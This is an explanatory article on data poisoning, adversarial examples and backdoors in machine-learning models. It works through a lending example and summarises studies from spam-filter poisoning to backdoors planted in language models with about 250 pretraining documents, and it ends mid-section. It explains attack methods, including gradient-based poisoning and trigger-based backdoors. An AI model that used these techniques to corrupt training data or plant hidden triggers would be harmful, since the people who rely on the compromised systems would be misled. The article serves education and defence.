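# Data poisoning and adversarial noise against AI systems, and the black-box attacks of Papernot et al. (2017)

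## What is the difference between contaminated data, data poisoning and adversarial noise?

Data poisoning and adversarial noise are two ways of making a machine-learning model fail. Such a model is software that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Data poisoning means tampering with those examples before the model learns from them. Adversarial noise consists of small, calculated changes to an input given to the model after training. Contaminated data is a wider term for any training examples that are wrong or belong to some other population, even if the cause is only a clerical mistake.

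Data poisoning and adversarial noise are both older than the current wave of AI. Many of the early targets were spam filters and network defences, which had opponents from the start. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date crafted inputs against spam filters to 2004. They date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, when researchers corrupted a tool that generated signatures for computer worms. They also counted more than 11,000 papers in the field posted between 2021 and July 2024.

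### A model that predicts loan default

Suppose a lender has records of 100,000 past loans. Each record holds some facts about the borrower, known as features, and an outcome, known as the label, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, this example uses only three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1: debt relative to income (*d*), the share of recent bills paid late (*l*) and time in the current job (*j*). Together the records are the training data.

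The model is a formula with some numbers left open:

*z* = *w*₁*d* + *w*₂*l* + *w*₃*j* + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *p* is the predicted probability of default, and the parameters *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ and *b* are numbers still to be determined. Statisticians call this form logistic regression. A large neural network follows the same scheme with billions of parameters instead of four.

To fill in the parameters, the lender needs a measure of error, the loss. A common choice is the squared difference between forecast and label. If the formula gives 0.55 for a borrower who in fact repaid, the loss on that record is (0.55 − 0)², or about 0.30. Training is the search for parameters that make the total loss over all the records as small as possible. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write it like this:

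*f*\* = argmin over *f* in *F* of Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Training picks the formula *f* in the permitted family *F* that has the smallest total loss ℓ over the records *x*ᵢ and their labels *y*ᵢ. The software usually looks for it using the gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the total loss changes as each parameter changes. It adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recalculates the gradient, and repeats.

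In the prediction stage that follows, the lender freezes the parameters and uses the model on new people. If training produced *w*₁ = 4, *w*₂ = 5, *w*₃ = −3 and *b* = −2, an applicant with *d* = 0.6, *l* = 0.2 and *j* = 0.4 gets *z* = 2.4 + 1.0 − 1.2 − 2 = 0.2 and *p* = 0.55. The lender refuses anyone above 0.5, so it refuses this applicant. The model, the cut-off and the resulting decision together make up a predictive system.

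Nothing in the training step checks whether a record is true. Every line in the file adds its term to the sum.

### Three ways for the data to be wrong

Suppose the lender buys a smaller firm that used 1 to mean "repaid", the opposite of the lender's convention, and merges the two databases. Several thousand records enter the training data with their labels reversed, and the model's parameters shift to fit them. Or suppose the smaller firm's records are accurate but describe farm loans, which borrowers repay once a year after the harvest. A late bill in March then means something different for these borrowers than for the lender's other customers. In both cases, the lender has contaminated its data by accident.

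Security researchers tend to leave out failures without an adversary, as Vassilev and colleagues do in their taxonomy. In *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) treat poisoning as one instance of an older problem, learning from noisy data, where the noise need not be deliberate. This broader view seems more useful to anyone who runs a loan model, because a reversed label has the same effect on the sum whoever reversed it.

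Data poisoning is deliberate contamination of training data. For example, a broker sends customers to the lender, which will use his records to train next year's model. He invents 500 borrowers with heavy debts, short job tenures and perfect repayment records, hoping that the model will give debt less weight and approve his real clients. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls, is about 0.5 percent. Whether that would be enough depends on the model and on where the invented records fall in the data.

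The broker has added records. An attacker with deeper access could alter existing ones. In the 2018 edition of *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues rank this power above insertion. A weaker attacker may not be able to choose the labels. If the lender records who repaid, the broker controls only the features, and his attack is what Vassilev and colleagues call clean-label poisoning.

Someone who contaminates data deliberately can choose which records to corrupt. The 2016 survey by Papernot and colleagues describes an experiment on support vector machines, a type of classifier that draws a boundary between two groups. An attacker who flipped labels at random had to flip about 40 percent of them to degrade the classifier. Starting with the records that the model classified most confidently reduced this to about 30 percent for a similar drop. This simple rule of thumb gave the attacker a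 modest gain, and both figures are far beyond what the broker could manage.

Adversarial noise changes the inputs to a finished model. If someone helping the applicant with the forecast of 0.55 knows the parameters, the helper can also use a gradient, this time with respect to the inputs. *z* rises by 4 for each unit of debt and by 5 for each unit of late bills, and falls by 3 for each unit of time in the job. So the helper lowers debt and late bills on the form by 0.05 each, to 0.55 and 0.15, and raises time in the job by 0.05, to 0.45. Together, these changes lower *z* by 0.05 × (4 + 5 + 3) = 0.6, to −0.4. *p* falls to 0.40, and the lender approves the loan.

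The altered form is an adversarial example, and 0.05 is the perturbation size, usually written ε, which is the largest change allowed to any one component of the input. The lender's model is unchanged, so the next applicant gets the answer she would have got anyway, which would not be true after the broker's attack.

A changed loan application is an adversarial example only if the figures change while the applicant's ability to repay stays the same. If she really pays off some of her debt, a lower forecast is correct. With pictures, the condition is that a person still sees the same thing. A loan form is harder to alter convincingly than a picture, because its fields have to agree with one another and with a payslip. Vassilev and colleagues note the same difficulty with network traffic and program files, where methods designed for images tend to produce inputs that could not exist. They cite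 evasion attacks on financial models only in passing. Success rates from image experiments can't be assumed to apply to lending.

Training time and prediction time are also harder to separate if the lender retrains every month on recent applications. A form that an attacker crafts in May is an input for prediction that month and a training record in June. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that continuous learning can make training-time attacks easier, and that gradual attacks may be hard to detect. In practice, an attack can be classed as poisoning if the attacker's data changed the model's parameters, even if that data first arrived as an input for prediction.

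### What the attacker wants

Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks along three axes, and most later schemes keep some version of them. The first is influence, which is whether an attack alters the training data (causative) or not (exploratory). The second is the kind of harm. An integrity attack gets something bad past the model, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless. The third is specificity, which ranges from one chosen input (targeted) to any input of a broad class (indiscriminate).

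Their running example was a network intrusion detector. Four years later, in *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) tied availability more closely to false alarms and worked through all eight combinations for a spam filter. The scheme also applies to the loan model if a future default replaces the spam message.

| | Integrity: a bad risk gets a loan | Availability: good risks get refusals |
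|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | A broker plants records to get one particular client approved | A rival plants records to get one particular firm refused |
| Causative, indiscriminate | A broker plants records so that any of his risky clients may pass | A rival plants so many bad records that the lender has to switch the model off |
| Exploratory, targeted | An applicant adjusts her own form until the forecast drops | Someone tampers with one sound applicant's form on its way to the lender |
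| Exploratory, indiscriminate | A fraud ring looks for any false profile that passes | Someone tampers with sound applicants' forms in bulk |

Vassilev and colleagues also divide attacks by timing, and call those at prediction time evasion. They add privacy to integrity and availability, to cover attackers who want to learn about the training data or copy the model. They divide poisoning by the attacker's goal, which can be general failure, errors on a few chosen inputs, or a backdoor. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The loan model might work normally except that it rates every applicant who requests an amount ending in 37 as safe.

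Backdoor attacks do not fit neatly into the 2006 scheme, which classifies attacks by whether the attacker alters the training data. As Vassilev and colleagues point out, a backdoor attacker needs control both during training, to plant the behaviour, and afterwards, to present the trigger.

Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, sort attacks by whether data or a model causes the harm and which of the two is harmed, rather than by timing. This puts poisoning in the same class as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot past its safety rules, although a jailbreak changes no training record. Their scheme helps trace how one attack leads to another, but it is less useful to a lender who has had a run of strange approvals and needs to know whether to inspect the database or the application forms.

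### What the attacker knows

The helper who moved each figure by 0.05 was carrying out a white-box attack, because the helper knew the model's parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the inside of the model and, in the strict version, the training data too. That is a lot to assume about a real attacker, but researchers study white-box attacks to see how a system holds up in the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows neither the parameters nor the training data and can at most send inputs, called queries, and look at the answers. A range of gray-box cases lies between the two, such as an attacker who knows what type of model the lender uses but not its parameters.

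An attacker learns more from a query that returns a score than from one that returns only a decision. If the lender's website returns "55 percent risk", an attacker can change one figure on the form and see how the score changes. If it returns only "refused", most small changes have no visible effect. Researchers call attacks that use scores "score-based" and those that use only decisions "decision-based".

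In 2016, *SoK* argued that training-time attacks also need some knowledge of the learning model, because the poisoner has to work out which records would do damage. The broker has a little of this knowledge, since he knows that debt counts against his clients.

Keeping the learning algorithm secret is a weak defence on its own. Barreno and colleagues assumed that attackers know it, as is usual in computer security.

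### Where the 2017 black-box attacks belong

Nicolas Papernot, the first author of *SoK*, also led the best-known black-box experiments. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues attacked image classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. The paper appeared at a conference in April 2017, and people usually cite it by that year.

Papernot et al. (2017) used adversarial noise, applied at prediction time, and altered none of the targets' training data. They opened ordinary customer accounts, uploaded a standard set of handwritten digits with the correct labels, and let each service train a classifier on it. The attack began only after this training. They sent queries to the target and used the answers to train an imitation of it (a substitute model) on their own machine. They then crafted noise against the substitute, and between 84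 and 96 percent of the altered images also fooled the real classifiers.

Papernot et al. (2017) comes up in discussions of poisoning partly because the attackers created training data, though they used it to train their own substitute model, never the target. Surveys also put the two topics side by side; Wang and Luan mention poisoning and the 2017 paper within a few lines of each other. Papernot and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training data of a model hosted by Google only when they studied defences, to test whether such training would make the model harder to fool.

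Vassilev and colleagues cause a smaller confusion when they describe the substitute model as trained with score-based queries. Papernot et al. (2017) describe an attacker who sees only labels. Amazon's service did return probabilities, but the researchers discarded them.

### The assumption that both attacks break

Poisoning and adversarial noise belong in one field because they attack the same assumption. Training minimises the loss on past records, while the lender cares about future applicants. Generalising from the records to the applicants is sound only if both come from the same population, or in statistical terms the same probability distribution. Barreno and colleagues call this assumption stationarity. Their 2010 paper points out that an attacker can break it with some control over either the training data or the data that the model receives later. *SoK* also traces most attacks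 to a mismatch between the training data and the later data.

The broker's 500 fake records make the lender fit its model to invented borrowers, whereas the doctored form makes it apply a model fitted to real borrowers to an invented one. A recession or an honest merger with a farm lender also breaks the assumption that the model will be used on the same kind of borrowers it was fitted to, even though there is no attacker.

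A good test score is weak protection against any of this. Careful lenders hold some records back from training and check the model's accuracy on them. But if those records come from the same merged file, they carry the same reversed labels, and the test marks a model correct for repeating the mistake. Accuracy is also an average, and rare inputs hardly affect it. As *SoK* points out, a model can therefore be badly wrong about rare kinds of input and still score well. An attacker can send such inputs at prediction time.

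## How can a few bad records in a merged database spoil a predictive model?

The lender that bought a smaller firm may have reversed labels in its merged file, but it may also have less obvious errors. If the lender divides a customer's debt by yearly income and the smaller firm divided it by monthly income, the smaller firm's customers appear twelve times as indebted as they are. Many programs then rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1, using the smallest and largest values in the file. If the largest value is a hundred times too big because someone entered pence as pounds, the rescaling squeezes almost every genuine value into the bottom hundredth of the range, even in records that were correct before the merge.

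Matching software can also combine records from different people. A father and son with the same name and address may become one customer, with the father's income and the son's missed payments. If the software instead fails to match two records of the same loan, that loan counts twice in the training loss. When one copy is used for training and the other for testing, the lender tests the model on a borrower from its training data. The merged firms may also define default differently. If one records a default after 90 days without payment and the other after 30, a model trained on the combined records won't predict default by either definition.

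Much of what researchers know about the effect of bad records comes from theory and from deliberate attacks, where the experimenter knows which records are bad, but this work also applies to accidents. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, began with ordinary causes of bad examples, such as an occasionally faulty teacher or unreliable transmission equipment. They argued that even rare hardware faults can badly mangle data, which makes it hard to justify assuming that errors will be well behaved, so they studied the worst case. A learner that can withstand the worst possible choice of bad records can also withstand an accident that spoils the same share of the data.

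### What one record does to an average and to a line

If a database has 100 records of a quantity whose true value is always 50, and a mix-up of units turns one of them into 5,000, the mean is (99 × 50 + 5,000) / 100 = 99.5, about twice what it should be. The median, the middle value once the records are in order, is still 50. If the bad record were 50,000, the mean would be 549.5 and the median would still be 50.

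A single extreme record can shift the mean a lot because the mean minimizes the total squared distance to the records, and squaring gives large distances much more weight. Some security tools rely directly on a mean. Papernot and colleagues describe an attack on an anomaly detector that raised an alarm whenever an input lay too far from the mean of recent data. The attackers inserted points that gradually shifted the mean, and the detector's boundary moved with it.

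Fitting a line by least squares has the same weakness. The points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4) lie exactly on a line with slope 1. Adding one bad record at (10, 0) changes the slope of the best-fitting line to about −0.05, and the upward trend disappears. The old line would miss the new record by 10, for a squared loss of 100, while the new line misses all six points a little, for a total squared loss of 13.2.

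| *x* | Recorded *y* | *y* on the new line | Miss | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.84 | −1.84 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.79 | −0.79 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.74 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.68 | 1.32 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.63 | 2.37 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.32 | −1.32 | 0.87 |

The last column gives each record's leverage, which measures how strongly the line follows that record. If someone raises the recorded *y* by 1, the line at that point rises by the leverage. For a straight line through *n* points the formula is

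leverage of record *i* = 1/*n* + (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² / Σ(*x*ⱼ − *x̄*)²

where *x̄* is the mean of the *x* values. Leverage depends only on *x*, and it grows with the square of the distance from the mean. The record at *x* = 10 has no neighbours to hold the line in place, so the line follows it 87 percent of the way.

An equally wrong record in the middle of the data does much less damage. The points (10, 0) and (2, −8) both lie 10 below the true line. Adding (2, −8) instead lowers the whole fitted line by 1.67 but leaves its slope at exactly 1.

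Searching for the largest errors can also mislead. In the table, the bad record misses the new line by 1.32, while the genuine records at (0, 0) and (4, 4) miss it by 1.84 and 2.37. An analyst who deleted the worst-fitting record would delete a genuine one. In a loan file, the high-leverage records are the unusual borrowers, and a merge with a different kind of lender adds many of them at once.

### How much contamination a model can bear

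The statistician Peter Huber gave the standard description of contaminated data in 1964. In his model the records come from a mixture:

(1 − *c*) × *G* + *c* × *B*

*G* is the genuine population, *c* is the contaminated share, and *B* can be any distribution. The analyst may know roughly how large *c* is but knows nothing about *B*.

A related measure is the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad records that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. One bad record can do this to a mean or a least-squares line, however many good ones there are, so their breakdown points approach zero as the file grows. The median breaks down only when half the records are bad. The median minimises absolute misses instead of squared ones, but fitting a line the same way does not protect it from a high-leverage record. In the six-point example, that method gives a slope of −0.25, which is even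 further from the truth. Other robust fitting methods do better.

With yes-or-no labels, no record can be wrong by a million, so the useful question is how often the finished model will err. Kearns and Li imagined a learner that receives examples one at a time. With probability 1 − *m* an example is genuine. With probability *m* an adversary supplies anything he likes, knowing the true rule, the population and the current state of the learning program. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below *e* once *m* reaches

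*e* / (1 + *e*)

The limit is about 4.8 percent malicious examples for an error of 5 percent, about 9.1 percent for an error of 10 percent, and just under 1 percent for an error of 1 percent.

Their proof uses two situations that produce identical data. It treats positive and negative examples as separate streams, but a simplified version with one stream shows the idea. Suppose that 5 of every 100 genuine borrowers are taxi drivers, and consider two worlds that differ only in whether those taxi drivers all default or all repay. In the first world, the adversary adds 5 invented taxi drivers who repaid. In the second, he adds 5 who defaulted. Either way, the lender sees 105 records, including 5 taxi drivers who defaulted and 5 who repaid, and cannot tell which world it is in. Any prediction it makes about taxi drivers will be wrong in one of the two worlds, where it will misjudge 5 percent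 of genuine borrowers. The adversary needs to add 5 of the 105 records, or 4.8 percent.

Neither more data nor a better algorithm helps, because the proportions stay the same. The theorem applies whenever the learner's possible rules include two that overlap in a suitable way, and nearly every useful family of rules includes such a pair.

The limit marks the contaminated share at which every method must fail, but a particular method may fail at a much smaller share. Kearns and Li also proved that a learner will probably keep its error below *e* if the malicious share is under *e*/4 and the learner finds a rule that disagrees with nearly as few records as possible in a large enough sample. Finding such a rule may take impractically long. For an error below 5 percent, this guarantee requires a malicious share under 1.25 percent.

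Learners that see only one kind of example are even more fragile. For rules that require several yes-or-no conditions to hold together, Kearns and Li showed that a learner using only positive examples can tolerate a share of bad examples below *e*/(*n* − 1), where *e* is the error allowed in the learned rule and *n* is the number of features. With 21 features and an allowed error of 5 percent, the limit is 0.25 percent.

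### Why random label errors do much less harm

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that theorists separate errors that an adversary picks from "benign" ones, which affect all examples in the same way. In the usual model of benign error, from Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, each label is flipped independently with the same probability *η*, which is below one half. Angluin and Laird showed that, for some families of rules, efficient algorithms can cope with any fixed flip rate below 50 percent. Kearns and Li contrast this result with their own limit of a few percent.

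The difference is easy to see in a group of similar borrowers. If a share *p* of them really default, the share that the data show after random flips is

*η* + (1 − 2*η*)*p*

Suppose random errors flip 20 percent of the labels. A group with a true default rate of 10 percent then appears to default at 26 percent, and a group with a true rate of 90 percent appears to default at 74 percent. A group at 50 percent stays at 50. The groups remain in the right order and on the right side of the 50 percent cut-off, so with enough data a lender could still make the right decisions. But its forecasts would be wrong, and if it used them to set interest rates, it would overcharge its safest customers. The errors also make real differences between groups look smaller, so the lender needs more records to detect them.

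The adversary who invents taxi drivers puts all his false records in one group, where there are enough of them to cancel out the true ones. He can also invent kinds of borrowers that don't exist. Kearns and Li point out that an adversary may give significant weight to examples that never occur in the real population, whereas a random label flip leaves the borrower's features unchanged.

Errors from a merger are seldom random in Angluin and Laird's sense. If the smaller firm contributed 4 percent of the merged file, reversed every label and lent mostly to farmers, the error rate could be close to 100 percent among farmers and near zero elsewhere. The overall error rate of 4 percent would not show this concentration.

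### An email that contains the dictionary

Experiments from 2008 to 2018 tested how much damage chosen records do in practice. The models were tiny by current standards, and the figures can't be applied to large neural networks.

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on the mail it receives, so an attacker can add training records by sending email. They also restricted the attacker, who could not forge his messages' headers or choose their training label, which was always spam.

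SpamBayes gives every word a score based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Before some smoothing, the score is

*P*(*w*) = *N*ₕ*S*(*w*) / (*N*ₕ*S*(*w*) + *N*ₛ*H*(*w*))

*N*ₛ and *N*ₕ are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and *S*(*w*) and *H*(*w*) are the numbers of each that contain the word *w*. A score near 1 suggests spam. The filter combines the scores of the most informative words in a message and classifies the message as legitimate, spam or unsure.

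Suppose the training data hold 5,000 messages of each kind, and a customer's surname appears in 10 legitimate messages and no spam, giving it a score of 0. If the attacker sends 101 spam messages containing the surname, its score rises to 505,000 / (505,000 + 51,010), or about 0.91. If those messages also contain a common word that had appeared in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, that word's score rises only from 0.09 to 0.23. Like the lone point at *x* = 10, the surname has few genuine records to support it.

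An attacker doesn't need to search for the most damaging message here, because words don't affect one another's scores and raising a word's score can never make a message look less like spam. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail does the most damage by including as many words as possible. The researchers tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old system of online discussion groups. The Usenet list worked better because it contained slang and common misspellings.

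They tested both lists on real messages, many of them from the energy company Enron. When 1 percent of 10,000 training messages came from the attacker, the filter misclassified 36 percent of legitimate mail in the Usenet version of the attack. The researchers judged that most users would gain nothing from the filter at that point.

As Nelson and colleagues noted, the figure of 1 percent understates the size of the attack, because the attack messages were very long. At 2 percent of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as all the original mail combined. The attacker therefore controlled more than 85 percent of the tokens in the training data.

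A second attack used knowledge of one particular message. The researchers imagined a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid and sends the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and staff. In a test with 20 target messages and an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed only 30 percent of a target's words changed how the filter classified 60 percent of the targets, using 300 attack messages. Other mail could still arrive normally, so the customer would have less reason to suspect the filter.

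### Choosing records by calculation

In most models, records interact. Adding one changes the parameters, and the new parameters change the effect of the next. The attacker therefore faces two problems, one inside the other:

*P*\* = argmax over *P* of *W*(*θ*\*(*P*))

where *θ*\*(*P*) = argmin over *θ* of *L*(*T* ∪ *P*, *θ*)

The inner problem, on the second line, is ordinary training. The lender combines its genuine records *T* with the planted records *P* and finds the parameters *θ* that minimize the loss *L*. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses *P*, within any limits on the number and content of the records, so that the trained model does as badly as possible on a measure *W*. *W* can be the error on a clean set of records if he wants general failure, or depend only on one client if he wants that client approved.

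The broker with his 500 invented borrowers was solving this problem by intuition. To solve it with a gradient, he would need to know how the error changes when he slightly changes a planted record. By the chain rule, that is the effect of the record on the model's parameters multiplied by the effect of the parameters on the error. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, note that this makes poisoning harder to compute than adversarial noise. An attacker who changes an input works with a model that is already trained, whereas a poisoner has to predict how the planted records will change the model.

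In the example of five points on a line, the attacker copies the genuine record (4, 4) and changes its outcome to 0. Adding (4, 0) to the data lowers the slope from 1 to 0.5 and raises the mean squared error on the genuine points from 0 to 0.75. He then increases the *x* value of his record, retraining the model each time. The error is 1.65 at *x* = 6, 2.11 at *x* = 8 and 2.29 at *x* = 10. The gains shrink, and he stops when they become negligible.

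Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, did the same with a classifier. A support vector machine places a boundary between two classes that leaves a wide gap, called the margin, between them. The boundary depends only on the training examples that lie at the edge of the gap, inside it or on the wrong side.

Their experiments were white-box, since the attacker knew the algorithm and the training data. The researchers suggested that a real attacker could use similar data instead. The attack ran as follows:

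1. The attacker copies an example from one class and gives it the label of the other.
2. He trains the machine on the genuine data plus this one bad example.
3. He measures the loss on separate validation examples, using Σ max(0, 1 − *y*ₖ*f*(*x*ₖ)). Here *y*ₖ is the correct label, +1 or −1, and *f*(*x*ₖ) is the machine's output. An example well on the correct side of the boundary adds nothing to this sum.
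4. He calculates the gradient of that loss with respect to the features of the bad example, and moves the example a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
5. He updates the machine and repeats from step 3 until the loss stops rising.

Step 4 is the difficult one because testing every possible move by retraining would take far too long. Biggio and colleagues instead used a known set of equations that a trained support vector machine satisfies. These equations must still hold after the bad example moves slightly, so solving them gives the shift in the boundary. The calculation works only while the same examples determine the boundary, so the steps must be tiny. If the bad example starts too close to the boundary of the class whose label it carries, it may stop influencing the machine, leaving no gradient to follow.

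On artificial data with two features, the bad example moved to the corner of the area the researchers allowed. With a straight boundary, leverage again meant that the possible damage had no upper limit, so the researchers had to impose one.

They then tried real handwritten digits, in pairs such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images each time. In the runs they show, one planted image raised the error on new digits from between 2 and 5 percent to between 15 and 20 percent. Mislabelling a randomly chosen image, which was how the attack began, raised the error much less. The attack also changed the planted images recognisably. The lower part of a 7 gradually straightened until the figure resembled a 1, the false label the attacker had given it, which made the image look less like a mistake.

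Those runs were favourable. Biggio and colleagues also averaged over many random draws of training images while adding more bad examples, and the results varied widely between draws. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) gives a better guide than the single image, reporting that in the same kind of experiment, at least 4 to 6 percent of the training data had to be bad examples to reach an error of 15 to 20 percent.

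The attack also depends on the attacker choosing the label, which Biggio and colleagues called an important practical limitation. In a spam filter, for example, users may decide what counts as spam. The calculated features must also belong to an email or loan application that could exist, which isn't a problem with images of digits.

### House prices, interest rates and drug doses

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, extended the method to linear regression, which predicts a number. The attacker has more freedom here because he can adjust a record's outcome as well as its features. They used three public data sets, covering house prices, interest rates on Lending Club loans, and doses of the blood thinner warfarin. They took 1,400 records from each, scaled every value to between 0 and 1, and tried poisoning rates from 4 to 20 percent.

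One poisoning attack started with copies of genuine records and moved each outcome to the opposite end of the scale. It then used gradients to adjust the records so that they did more damage to the model. In the worst case, the poisoned model's mean squared error was about 156 times that of the clean model.

Such an error matters for warfarin because the gap between too little and too much of the drug is narrow. With LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, a poisoning rate of 20 percent changed the forecast dose by at least 139 percent for half of the patients and by at least 359 percent for a tenth of them. (The paper's summary describes these figures as average changes, but its table lists them as quantiles, so they are the minimum changes for each group.) An increase of 139 percent would raise a weekly dose of 30 milligrams to about 72. At a poisoning rate of 8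 percent, half the forecasts still changed by 75 percent or more. No patient took any of these doses, and a doctor might well question a sudden doubling.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020), a later study of warfarin data, found a much smaller effect with a different attack, which raised the mean absolute error by up to 31 percent. The two results use different measures and can't be compared directly, but the 2018 figures clearly don't describe every attack on a dosing model.

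Jagielski and colleagues also tested a faster attack that needs no gradient. The attacker estimates the features' averages and how they vary together, generates fake records with the same pattern, and pushes each value to one end of its range. He then queries the model to decide which extreme outcome would do more harm. On the loan data, this took about a hundredth of a second, compared with 160 seconds for the gradient attack on LASSO. The faster attack was usually less effective, but it did 11 percent better against LASSO on the loan data.

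Keeping the training data secret offered limited protection. Bad records that the researchers calculated from a substitute data set usually did about as much damage as records calculated from the real one. The main exception was a model of house prices, where the error was about half as large.

The loan data proved harder to damage than data that closely followed a line. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that genuine loans already lie scattered around any line, so a planted record stands out less and has less influence on the model. The clean model's error was also high to begin with, which left less accuracy to destroy. Even the lowest poisoning rate they tested, 4 percent, was eight times the share the broker controls with his 500 invented borrowers.

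## How can poisoned data plant a hidden fault, and how many records does it take?

Jagielski and colleagues' poisoned dosing model gave wildly wrong forecasts for half of the patients, so anyone comparing its forecasts with past doses would soon have noticed. To avoid detection, an attacker needs a fault that appears only on inputs he chooses. One example is the loan model that rates applicants as safe whenever they request an amount ending in 37.

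Suppose the lender keeps 10,000 past loans for testing, and 100 of them are for amounts ending in 37. If 10 of those 100 borrowers defaulted, the backdoor adds at most 10 mistakes and lowers the measured accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. For a model that is right about 90 percent of the time, chance differences in which loans are in the test file typically move the score by about 0.3 points in either direction. If no genuine borrower asks for an amount ending in 37, the backdoor does not change the test score.

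The three-feature formula couldn't represent this rule because it doesn't use the amount requested. A hidden fault requires a model, such as a neural network, with enough parameters to learn an exception without disturbing its other predictions.

### Poisons with correct labels

*Poison Frogs!* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker can make an image classifier misclassify one input of his choice even if, like the broker, he can't choose the labels.

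The attack exploits a common shortcut. Because training an image network from scratch is expensive, developers often take a trained network, freeze all its layers except the last, and retrain that one for their own task. The frozen layers turn each picture into a list of numbers that describes it, and the last layer draws a boundary between the descriptions of, say, dogs and fish.

The attacker picks a photo of a fish that he wants the classifier to call a dog. He also picks an ordinary photo of a dog, and alters it by solving

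*x*\* = argmin over *x* of ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*t*)‖² + *k*‖*x* − *s*‖²

Here *t* is the fish photo, *s* is the original dog photo, and *h* gives the internal description of a picture. The first term pulls the altered photo's description towards that of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to the original dog photo, and *k* sets the balance between the two. The altered photo still looks like a dog, so an honest person correctly labels it "dog" and it enters the training data. Retraining then moves the boundary to put this photo on the dog side. The fish photo, which the attacker never has to alter, ends up on the dog side too because its description is nearly identical.

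Shafahi and colleagues attacked 1,099 target photos, each time adding one poisoned photo to a training set with 900 photos of each animal. Every attack worked. Accuracy on the other photos fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5 percent.

That perfect score depended on the layers being frozen and the attacker knowing them. When the developer retrains the whole network, its internal descriptions change and it can learn to tell the poisoned dog from the fish, so one poisoned photo is no longer enough. Shafahi and colleagues then needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint overlay of the target picture, to get that one picture misclassified.

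### Triggers

A backdoor is much more useful to the attacker, because the same trigger works on any input he can add it to. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the idea for neural networks in *BadNets*. They considered a company that pays someone else to train its model or downloads a finished one.

The attacker copies some training images, adds a small mark to each copy, and gives the copies the label he wants. The network can lower its loss on these copies most easily by learning to assign that label whenever the mark is present. It continues to use the ordinary features to classify unmarked images, because those features still predict their labels.

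In a test on handwritten digits, the mark was a few bright pixels in a corner. The network's error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without poisoned data, yet it misclassified more than 99 percent of the marked digits. The attack still worked when marked images made up only 10 percent of the training data. In a system for reading US traffic signs, the mark was a yellow square about the size of a sticky note, and the network took more than 90 percent of marked stop signs for speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also photographed a real stop sign with a real note stuck on it, and the network took that for a speed-limit sign too. When they retrained the network to read Swedish signs, some of the fault carried over, and the mark lowered its accuracy by 25 percent on average.

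Unlike the poisoned dog images, these training images carry wrong labels, so someone who checked them by hand would find stop signs labelled as speed limits. Most outsiders would also be unable to poison 10 percent of a training set. For both reasons, backdoors seemed to be a problem mainly for firms that let strangers train their models.

### 250 documents

Large language models give attackers more control over training data, because much of that data comes from strangers. In the first and longest stage of training, pretraining, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text, mostly from the public web. The model learns to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The next token serves as the label, so nobody has to label the text. Whoever writes a web page therefore controls both its features and its labels, which is more control than the broker had.

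Researchers had usually measured the size of such attacks as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, for example, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who controls 0.1 percent of the data, which is 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead. They worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They tested each of these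 eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random in the data, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The planted fault was deliberately crude. The model was meant to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens.

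To measure gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, a standard gauge of how predictable a text is:

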